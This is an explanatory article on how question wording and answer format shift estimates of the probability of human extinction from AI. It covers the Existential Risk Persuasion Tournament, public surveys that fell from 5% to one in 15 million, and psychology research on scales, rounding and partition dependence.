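# How question wording and answer format change estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI

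## What is being estimated, and how far apart are experts and superforecasters?

Nobody can measure the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, so researchers ask people to estimate it in surveys and forecasting tournaments. The answers range from a tiny fraction of one percent to tens of percent. One of the largest efforts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to collect and improve forecasts, ran in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among domain experts (participants recruited for their knowledge of AI) and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy on short-range questions).

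Some of the spread in these estimates comes from disagreement about AI, but some may come from the elicitation format, meaning whether people answer with a percentage, odds, a slider, a set of categories or a year. The format can change answers greatly, at least among the public, whose median answer was 5% in one format and one in 15 million in another.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses the two numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the AI extinction question.) The superforecasters had earned that name in earlier tournaments, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost in a year or two. The organisers recruited experts through research labs, university departments, think tanks, blogs and Twitter. They screened hundreds of applicants and chose 32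 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. The often-quoted 3% figure is the median estimate of only 29 AI experts.

In the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on a list of 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe.

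*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a podcast interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, explains the four stages. First, each person forecast alone. Next, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, with experts from all fields mixed together, and members could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged the two kinds of team so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other directly. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

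Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, even though both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gave an estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Those whose predictions came closest earned a better score. The best fifth of each group at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. The expert figure is based on five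 people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters had an advantage mainly in predicting one another, and they are a small social circle that talks about forecasting a lot.

It is not yet known whether either group is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimate of long-run risk.

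### The question and the form of the answer

Participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Under this definition, a world with 4,000 survivors counts as extinction, but one in which billions of people live on with no say over their future does not. A separate question covered catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive. Karger told Rodriguez that the organisers spent about six months on definitions like these because earlier writers on AI risk had grouped together outcomes ranging from mild annoyance to extinction.

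The institute publishes the answers as percentages. Participants could evidently answer far below 1%, since the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 is 0.0001%, or one in a million. Rounding therefore does not explain the gap between the groups, as it might have if the format had accepted only whole percentages and forced people with such low estimates to choose between 0 and 1%.

The tournament's median forecasts for human extinction by 2100 from all causes together were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These figures are sometimes given as the forecasts for AI alone, and Karger himself recalls them that way at one point in the interview.

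Two other projects supply much of the remaining evidence on AI extinction estimates. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) polls researchers who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group, ran it in 2016 (352 replies), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024. Respondents fill in a questionnaire without working in teams or debating their answers.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a later project of the Forecasting Research Institute, began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and over a thousand members of the public. The institute asks the same panel new questions in repeated waves to track how views change.

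### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the distance between 3% and 0.38% is subtraction, which gives 2.6 percentage points. Division gives a ratio of about 7.9.

The third measure uses odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, and 0.38% means about 1 to 262. The experts' odds are 8.1 times the superforecasters'. For rare events this odds ratio is nearly the same as the plain ratio, because 1−p is close to 1. For likely events they come apart: 99% is only 1.1 times 90%, but the odds are 11 times as high. (In surveys, an "odds" format usually means an answer of the form "1 in 263". Strictly that is a probability written as a fraction, and the odds are 1 to 262.)

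Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base-ten logarithms, each increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten, or one order of magnitude. The expert median is −1.51 on this scale and the superforecaster median is −2.42, so they are 0.91 orders of magnitude apart.

The choice of measure matters a great deal when probabilities are small. The table gives the XPT's AI medians, as Hadshar reports them, and three gap columns calculated from them.

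| Outcome and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 2.30 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 | 1.57 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8.1 | 0.91 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 | 1.55 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 7.2 | 0.85 |
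| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6.3 | 0.80 |

As the forecast horizon lengthens, the gap between experts and superforecasters grows in percentage points, from almost nothing for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100, but shrinks on the log-odds scale, from a factor of 200 to a factor of 8.

The disagreement about AI extinction also looks much less unusual next to other risks when it is measured as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. A reader's comment below the announcement gives the medians for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 as 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters. That gap is less than half a point, against 2.6 points for AI, but the ratio is 7.4, almost the same as for AI.

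The better measure depends on the question. Percentage points suit decisions, because the expected loss from a risk is proportional to its probability. Log-odds suit questions about belief and evidence, because evidence multiplies odds. For example, a superforecaster would move from 0.38% to 3% after seeing evidence that is 8.1 times as likely if AI will cause human extinction as if it will not.

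Log-odds also suit the study of how format affects small probabilities. Suppose a format made every answer ten times smaller. The experts' 3% would fall by 2.7 percentage points and the superforecasters' 0.38% by about a third of a point, so the effect would look large for the experts and negligible for the superforecasters. In log-odds, the two drops would be almost equal, and each would be slightly larger than the gap between the groups.

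A probability of zero has no finite log-odds, so anyone who averages log-odds has to drop such answers or replace them with a small number, and the result can depend heavily on which number they choose. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly 0.

The median avoids this, which is one good reason to use it. It is the middle answer, with half the group above and half below, so it does not depend on how far out the extreme answers lie. When probabilities are small, a few high answers can dominate the mean. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. Real forecasts can show a similar gap. In July 2019, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of the probability that no humans would be alive at the start of 2100 had a median of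 1% and a mean of 8%. Converting the answers from percentages to odds also keeps them in the same order, so the same person stays in the middle. The mean of the same answers can differ widely depending on whether it is taken in percentages or in log-odds.

### Same event or different event

When two ways of asking produce two different numbers, the interpretation depends on whether both concern the same event.

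Some rewordings of a question are equivalent. For example, "5%" and "1 in 20" are the same claim, so a consistent person who gives one must accept the other. Less obviously, the same is true of fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. A fixed-year question gives a date and asks for the probability of extinction by then, while a fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks for the date by which it is reached. Someone who puts extinction by 2100 at 3% has to answer "2100" when asked for the year by which the probability reaches 3%. If the two answers don't match, the difference is an elicitation artifact, meaning that it comes from how the question was put and not from a difference in the underlying belief.

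Researchers usually look for artifacts by splitting a sample at random and giving each half a different format. The two halves should hold similar beliefs, so a difference in medians too large to be chance must come from the format. Such an experiment cannot show which format is closer to what people believe. Some respondents may have no settled number in mind, only a sense that the event is very unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He said that most of what forecasting research has established about method comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

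Other rewordings change the event being estimated. Some survey questions cover extinction alone, while others cover extinction or disempowerment, meaning a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without deaths. The second event includes the first, so anyone who gives it a lower probability has made a mistake. How much higher its probability should be depends on how likely the person thinks AI is to disempower humanity without killing everyone. Adding a condition also changes what is being estimated. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will arrive by 2070 can reasonably give a much higher probability of extinction by 2100 when told to assume that it will.

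In 2023, in a follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some sceptical about AI risk and some concerned. According to Karger, the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also gives their medians for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups therefore differ by a factor of 250 on the first question and nearly agree on the second. These answers are consistent because the second question covers more outcomes and a longer period.

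ESPAI's best-known figures are for extinction or disempowerment, but people often quote them next to the XPT's 3%, which is for extinction only, as if both were for the same event. The 3% and the 0.38% are comparable because both groups answered the same question. The answer format could still explain part of the gap between them, but only if it affected one group more than the other.

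## Why did the public's answer fall from 5% to one in 15 million?

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two surveys of the public about human extinction by 2100. The second went to people from the same sample as the first but collected their estimates in a different format.

### The two surveys

The first survey had 912 respondents, all college graduates. The institute recruited them on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to fill in surveys. According to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, they came largely from the UK and the US and answered a subset of the tournament's questions. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

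Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and those of the experts (6% and 3%). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

The researchers then went back to these people with a second survey. Karger's reasoning was that someone who writes down a low number often doesn't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, so it might help to have some known probabilities for comparison. The institute gave respondents ten examples, including these three:

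- a coin flip comes up tails (1 in 2)
- a person dies from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million)

Respondents then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in a value for X. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Estimates of catastrophe were also much lower.

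A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 1 in 15 million is odds of 1 to 14,999,999, so the odds fell by a factor of about 790,000 (14,999,999 ÷ 19). For AI, the same calculation starts from odds of 1 to 49, or a probability of 2%.

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1 in X | Odds fell by a factor of | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 790,000 | 5.9 |
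| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 610,000 | 5.8 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. Almost any expensive policy to reduce the risk would look worthwhile at 5% but wasteful at 1 in 15 million.

The ratio of the median estimate for all causes to the median for AI barely changed, from 2.5 in percentages to 2 in the 1-in-X format. Respondents may have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other risks but almost no stable sense of how large any of these risks is. Two pairs of medians are weak evidence for this, though, and someone who picks a tiny number for one question may just pick a similar one for the next.

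### The answer format and the examples changed together

In the second survey, the institute changed the answer format and gave respondents a list of examples. Either change, or both together, could have caused the fall, and nobody can separate their effects using these medians alone.

Having answered the question before may also have affected people's second answer. Someone who says 5%, then sees the same question next to a list that mentions lightning deaths, could reasonably take this as a hint that 5% was too high. A group that answered twice in percentages would show how much people change their answers just because they are asked again. Repetition alone seems very unlikely to move a median by a factor of 790,000, but it could have made the examples more persuasive.

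Readers argued about the cause in the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. One thought that the answer format mattered a lot, because people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events that could easily go either way, such as elections. On this view, a question in odds makes people think of tiny numbers, and a question in percentages makes them think of numbers between about 5 and 95. The commenter added that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while a one-in-a-thousand chance feels high, though they are equal. If the commenter is right, most of the fall should remain even when respondents are given very few examples.

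Another commenter expected the examples to matter more, and offered a small bet on it. The examples would work through anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. A respondent who has just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president would start from a very small number. The medians fit this account well. One in 15 million is only 1.5 times rarer than the president example, and one in 30 million is three times rarer.

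The second commenter also proposed an experiment to settle the matter. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, with the lightning death written as 0.0003% and the newborn president as 0.00001%. The other group would answer in odds after seeing much more common events:

- a die lands on 5 (1 in 6)
- two people in a room of ten share a birthday (1 in 9)
- a randomly chosen American adult identifies as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (1 in 14)
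- a person dies in a car accident at some point in their life (1 in 100)

If the odds format itself lowers answers, the people who answer in odds should give far lower estimates, even though they see common examples. If rare examples lower answers, the people who see them and answer in percentages should give the lower estimates. If both groups stay near 5%, that would suggest the fall needs both odds and rare examples.

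### Evidence that the examples matter

The first commenter also suggested that people anchor on the range from 1 to 99 when asked for a percentage. Other answers in the first survey count against a strict version of this claim. The public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or one in 100,000, so at least half of the respondents gave answers far below 1%.

However, their median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher. This probably wasn't a careful estimate of the risk that twenty more years would add. Perhaps many people wrote a number close to zero for the near date, then chose the smallest percentage people ordinarily use once extinction seemed at all possible. This is a guess, since medians don't show how any one person's answer changed, but it would explain how the same format could produce both tiny answers and answers of a few percent.

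A later survey gives more direct evidence about the effect of the examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute surveyed the public again after cutting the rarest events from the list, and that several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. The list clearly affected these respondents' answers. Karger didn't say how many there were or how far the median moved, so the result doesn't rule out a separate effect of using odds.

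Even if the list caused most of the fall, we still wouldn't know whether it made the answers better or worse. The examples might help people by teaching them what small probabilities look like, or mislead them by suggesting what kind of answer the researcher expects.

Karger gave a small demonstration of how examples can help. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed it was lower than one in a million. He then told her the chance of dying from lightning is about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to one in 70,000. He said the true figure is around one in 50,000. Her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second by a factor of about 1.4.

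In this case a rare example raised the estimate by a factor of at least 14, so a list of rare events doesn't have to lower every answer. The list gave Rodriguez something to reason from, because she knew roughly how stings compare with lightning. But one successful guess is only an illustration, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples help on average.

It is also much harder to compare lightning with extinction. Insurance records and death certificates show how often lightning kills people, and last year's figures are a good guide to this year's. There are no such records for human extinction. Karger accepted this difference but thought researchers could work up to the harder cases gradually, for instance by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past figures would help less with that question.

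The answers from the shortened list look more like anchoring than learning. Someone who had learned from the examples that extinction is less likely than a newborn becoming president should still think so after the institute removes that example, and could still write in a very large X. Choosing the lowest probability on the list suggests that the person wanted to rate extinction as extremely unlikely and used the list to decide what number that meant.

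### Did either answer report a belief?

If the typical respondent really believed the first answer, they thought extinction by 2100 was 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning. The second answer implies that extinction is 50 times less likely than such a death. These beliefs are incompatible, and nothing respondents learned about AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics between the surveys explains the change. A person could reasonably revise an estimate after seeing a useful comparison, but a revision this large suggests that respondents had little basis for the original number.

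There are some reasons to trust the second answer. Respondents had more information when they gave it, and anyone who still believed in a 5% chance could have said so in the 1-in-X format by writing 20. There is also weak evidence that the percentages were too high. When the institute later checked the short-run forecasts, members of the public who had forecast more accurately tended to have given lower estimates of extinction risk. Some of the higher estimates may have come from people who are bad at handling probabilities, or better forecasters may have different beliefs about the world. Either way, this pattern doesn't support a fall of anything like six orders of magnitude.

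The public's second answer is also strange compared with the tournament forecasts. Superforecasters, the least worried of the tournament's main groups, put AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million. The public's second answer for AI extinction by 2100 is 30 times lower, even though it covers seventy more years. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 is one in 10,000. That is 1,500 times higher than the public's second answer for all causes combined. The superforecasters may be wrong, but they spent months on these questions, and it would be surprising if online survey respondents had found good reasons to go so much lower.

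It seems more likely that many respondents had a view of the risk but no number in mind. The first commenter suggested that some people want to say extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely" and express this with wildly different numbers depending on how the question is put. An answer of 5% or 2% can seem natural when the question asks for a percentage, and one in 15 million can seem just as natural after a list of odds that goes as low as a newborn's chance of becoming president. If so, the difference between the two surveys comes almost entirely from how the question was asked, and neither number is a good guide to how large people think the risk is.

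Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of the same problem outside the surveys. He recalled a *New York Times* podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. As Karger paraphrased it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the journalist asked whether she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Khan evidently meant this figure to be reassuring, although most people who work on these risks would call it alarming.

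If this reading is right, the surveys still contain some information. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" has ruled out both "impossible" and "likely", and may also be able to say which dangers worry them more. But they can't say whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, which a government would need to know to decide how much to spend on prevention.

### Would experts and superforecasters move as much?

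The institute gave the examples and the 1-in-X question only to the public. The first commenter asked whether experts and superforecasters would also give much lower estimates in this format, and whether the high estimates of AI risk were "merely an anchoring bias artifact".

A member of the institute's staff replied in a personal capacity. The team had thought a lot about how question wording might affect answers when it designed the tournament, but had not spent much time on this effect, and its size in the public survey surprised them. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views about the risks, which left less room for the format to change their answers, and because superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

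These are sensible reasons. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Someone who has worked on the subject that long has probably settled on a number, or at least a range, before being asked. But that number could itself have been influenced by the percentage format, if the person has always heard and discussed the risk in percentages. Only 11% of the superforecasters reported that many hours, so the case for them rests mostly on their skill with numbers.

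The commenter agreed that the effect would be smaller for experts, and smaller still for superforecasters, but said it could still be very large. If the public's answer fell by six orders of magnitude, superforecasters' answers might fall by three and experts' by four. That would be consistent with everything the employee had said, yet the estimates would change completely. On these invented figures, the superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction would fall from 0.38% to about one in 260,000 and the experts' from 3% to about one in 330,000, leaving the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. The commenter didn't claim that this would happen, only that no one had checked.

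Karger made a point similar to Rodriguez and Harris's. Because the public began with roughly the same numbers as the superforecasters and experts, he thought the size of the public's revision should make people hesitate to treat 0.3% or 3% as correct. He also said that researchers who use the tournament's figures in their models should perhaps add more uncertainty, because no one knows how much the figures reflect true beliefs and how much they reflect the choice of format.

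### Later work on small probabilities

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute still had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, though he said it might. It had begun a large experiment, led by its collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability.

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, so the experiment uses questions with known answers. Researchers can ask people for the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone, vary the way they ask, and see which method brings answers closest to the true rate. Karger said some methods were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but the team had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts by then, and he didn't know whether the result would hold up. He expected examples from across the whole range of probabilities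 to help, because most people rarely have to think about events as unlikely as one in 10,000.

As of October 2026, the institute does not appear to have published the results of this experiment. No one seems to have published a version of the public survey that tests the odds format separately from the examples, or one that asks AI experts and superforecasters the 1-in-X question.

In another of the institute's studies of answer formats, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people recruited online forecast a range of quantities. In one format they gave the probability that a quantity would fall in some range, and in the other they gave the value that it had a stated chance of staying below. Each person answered two sets of questions twice, in the first and fifth surveys of the series, with the formats reversed the second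 time. A similar design could show how each person's answers change between percentages and odds. However, the questions were about continuous quantities, not very unlikely events, so the results don't show what an expert who answered 3% would have said if asked for one in X.

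## How does an answer scale shape a small probability?

The two public surveys can't show the effect of answer format alone, because the second also added examples. Psychologists have changed only the format, mostly in questions about violence, illness and everyday chances. Their experiments point to four influences on the number a person gives: the values printed on the scale, the habit of answering in round numbers or "fifty-fifty", the number of categories offered, and how fully the question describes the event.

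### The values printed on the scale

One of the clearest experiments comes from mental health law. In most US states, a court can commit someone to hospital against their will only if the person is mentally ill and dangerous, so it matters how clinicians judge the chance that a patient will harm someone. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 191 people, most of them students, short descriptions of 32 imaginary patients, including a 25-year-old bus driver with no history of assault who rarely became very angry. For each patient, participants circled the probability that the patient would harm someone in the next three years.

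About half of the participants used a coarse scale, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The rest used a fine scale, with options for "less than 1 chance in 1,000", 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, then every five points up to 40%, and a single box for anything above 40%. Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment with eight of the descriptions and 137 forensic clinicians, who had practiced for an average of 12 years.

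| | Coarse scale | Fine scale |
|---|---|---|
| Students: mean probability | 44% | 12% |
| Students: answers of 10% or less | 11% | about two-thirds |
| Students: average position of the mark | 44% of the way up | 40% of the way up |
| Clinicians: mean probability | 41% | 19% |
| Clinicians: answers of 10% or less | 20% | 49% |
| Clinicians: average position of the mark | 41% of the way up | 51% of the way up |

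The positions, calculated from the published counts, suggest that the students put their marks at almost the same height on both scales, although the numbers printed at that height were very different. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the probabilities as a rating scale, on which a mark in the middle means "medium" whatever number is printed beside it. The clinicians placed their marks higher on the fine scale, as they should have, but not nearly high enough to give the same probability on both scales.

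People were much more consistent in comparing the patients' dangerousness than in assigning probabilities. The students' average ratings of the 32 patients on the two scales correlated at 0.95 (the maximum is 1), and the clinicians' ratings of eight patients correlated at 0.99. The clinicians also called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever scale they used. Much like the public in the two extinction surveys, they had a stable opinion of the risk but did not attach a consistent probability to it.

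The fine scale isn't a neutral standard for judging the coarse one. Someone who thought a patient was 70% likely to be violent had only one box to choose on the fine scale, and the six boxes for 10% or less may have led people to think low answers were normal.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Scales with more room for small values again produced lower estimates. Teaching the clinicians to make such judgments did not remove the effect, and neither did asking for frequencies, such as 10 out of 100 patients, instead of probabilities.

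The frequency format had an effect of its own. Clinicians gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies, but they rated a patient as a higher risk at "10 out of 100" than at "10%". *Communicating violence risk*, by Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, reports that clinicians in the 2000 study were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues suggest that frequencies call up more frightening images, presumably because the reader pictures the people who commit the violence.

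This fits the remark, made in the debate over the public survey, that 0.1% feels low while one in a thousand feels high. It could also explain the lower estimates, because if every number sounds more alarming as a frequency, a person needs a smaller number to express the same worry.

A scale can also let people mark very small probabilities without changing how they mark large ones. Medical researchers designed a scale that runs from 0 to 100%, with a picture of a magnifying glass over the part below 1%, where the markings are logarithmic. They tested it on about 200 people, half of them veterans and their relatives and half university staff and students. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and about 1 in 100,000 with the magnifying glass. Estimates for likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, did not change.

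Changing the answer scale alone lowered the sextuplets estimate by three orders of magnitude, which makes it more plausible that the answer format caused part of the fall in the public's extinction estimates. The lower sextuplets estimate was also clearly more accurate, since far fewer than one in a hundred births produce sextuplets.

The same researchers tested a "1 in X" format, and it did worse than the magnifying glass and two ordinary scales on every measure. Answers in this format matched people's own ranking of the events less well, changed more when people answered again two weeks later, and were more often missing or wrong. The format is awkward because a larger number means a smaller risk. Some of the very low extinction estimates in the public survey may therefore come from people who struggled with the format.

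### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People who type in their own percentage instead of choosing from listed options still tend to answer 0, 50 or 100 too often.

Rounding distorts answers much more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Rounding 48% to 50% raises the odds by a factor of 1.08, but rounding 0.4% to 1% raises them by a factor of 2.5, and rounding 0.4% to 0 makes a small risk look impossible. A format that accepts decimals, like the tournament's, lets people avoid this rounding, but they may still round.

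Surveys that ask for a probability can get too many answers of 50%, even when the event is plainly unlikely. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found this "blip" at 50 in surveys that had asked for the chance of events such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies of their own, they traced it to questions that leave a blank for the number. It disappeared when people chose from a printed set of options.

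The excess of 50s seems to come from ordinary speech, where "it's fifty-fifty" often means "it might happen or it might not, and I can't tell which". Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) argue in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* that people write 50 to express this phrase without intending the number 50%. If so, the answer reflects the person's ignorance and gives very little information about the risk. The excess is largest among people who are less comfortable with numbers.

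Researchers have tried two ways of dealing with such answers. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, worked on redistributing the surplus 50s across the rest of the scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked in a follow-up question whether each answer was a good estimate or the person didn't know.

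In a survey about extinction, a few answers of 50% are enough to dominate the mean. They usually distort the median less, but they can still raise it. Suppose a fifth of respondents write 50% without meaning it as a real estimate, and everyone else gives a lower figure. The median of all the answers is then the 62nd percentile of the real estimates instead of the 50th. Estimates of AI extinction range over several orders of magnitude, so those two percentiles can be far apart.

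Printing a set of options removes the excess 50s, but then the answers depend on which options the researcher prints.

### An equal split among the categories

Many surveys ask people to divide 100% among several categories. Someone who knows nothing about the categories has no reason to favour any of them, so an equal split is a natural starting point. But the researcher chooses the number of categories, and that number determines the size of each equal share. Partition dependence is the tendency of judged probabilities to move towards an equal split among whichever categories the question offers or suggests.

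Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that a small change of wording is enough to change people's probability judgments. Some people judged the probability "that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week", which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. Others judged the probability "that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. Both wordings describe the same event.

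Ding and Feldman collect the original results in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Across questions of this kind, 19% of people who saw the two-way wording answered as if all the possible outcomes were equally likely (one in seven for the weather question), compared with 49% of those who saw the many-way wording. Estimates also differed when people had some real information. In another of the original experiments, people read an excerpt from a job candidate's letter of recommendation, and their median estimate of the probability that the candidate would succeed was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording.

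These experiments were small, with 73 people in the study of job candidates. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original experiments with 603 Americans and called the result a mostly successful replication. The effect appeared in most scenarios but was weaker than in the original experiments. They found no consistent support for it in one of the judgment questions or in an experiment where people chose between bets.

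Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people begin with equal probabilities for all the categories and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple formula captures the idea:

answer = w × (1/k) + (1 − w) × belief

Here k is the number of categories, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to the equal split. If w is 0, the answer equals the belief, and if w is 1, the person ignores what they know and divides the total evenly. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on ways to reduce partition dependence, uses a model of the same general form.

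Suppose someone believes an event has a probability of 0.1% and gives the equal split a weight of 0.2. With five categories, the equal split is 20%, so the answer is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 4.1%. With two categories, the equal split is 50% and the answer is about 10.1%. The table gives the answers for other believed probabilities at the same weight.

| Belief | Answer with five categories | Answer with two categories |
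|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |

When a probability is small, the number of categories determines almost all of the answer. With five categories, someone who believes the probability is 1% answers 4.8%, and someone who believes it is 0.01% answers 4.0%. The first belief is a hundred times the second, but both people could easily round their answers to 5%. The same five categories have little effect on the answer of someone who believes the probability is near 20%.

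A weight of 0.2 seems reasonable for people who know a little about the subject, based on a rough estimate from the study of job candidates and the weaker effects in the replication. In the study, the two-way wording starts people at 50% and the many-way wording starts them somewhere between 0 and 50%, so the starting points are less than 50 points apart. If the formula is right and both groups had similar beliefs, the 17-point difference in their answers implies a weight of more than 0.34. The weaker effects in the replication suggest a lower figure.

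Specialists might rely less on an equal split because they know more about the subject, but they aren't necessarily immune to it. Ding and Feldman describe a hiring study in which experienced human resources professionals, like other people, spread their choices more evenly across whichever groups the researchers had sorted the applicants into.

The weight on the equal split, w, also can't stay the same from one question to the next. An ordinary question about extinction has two possible outcomes, so with a weight of 0.2 nobody would answer below 10%. But the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, so the median respondent's weight could be at most 0.00002. People evidently drop the equal split when an event seems nearly impossible to them. The formula is therefore most useful for showing how large the effect could be, and it can't recover anyone's true belief without a separate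 estimate of w.

### Naming the ways it could happen

Describing the event in more detail can also change people's answers. A survey might ask for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or for the probability that AI causes human extinction through an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, the seizure of essential infrastructure or any other means. Both versions cover the same outcomes, so a consistent person would give the same answer to each. But Tversky and Koehler argued in 1994 that people tend to give a higher probability when an event is described in more detail, an effect known as unpacking.

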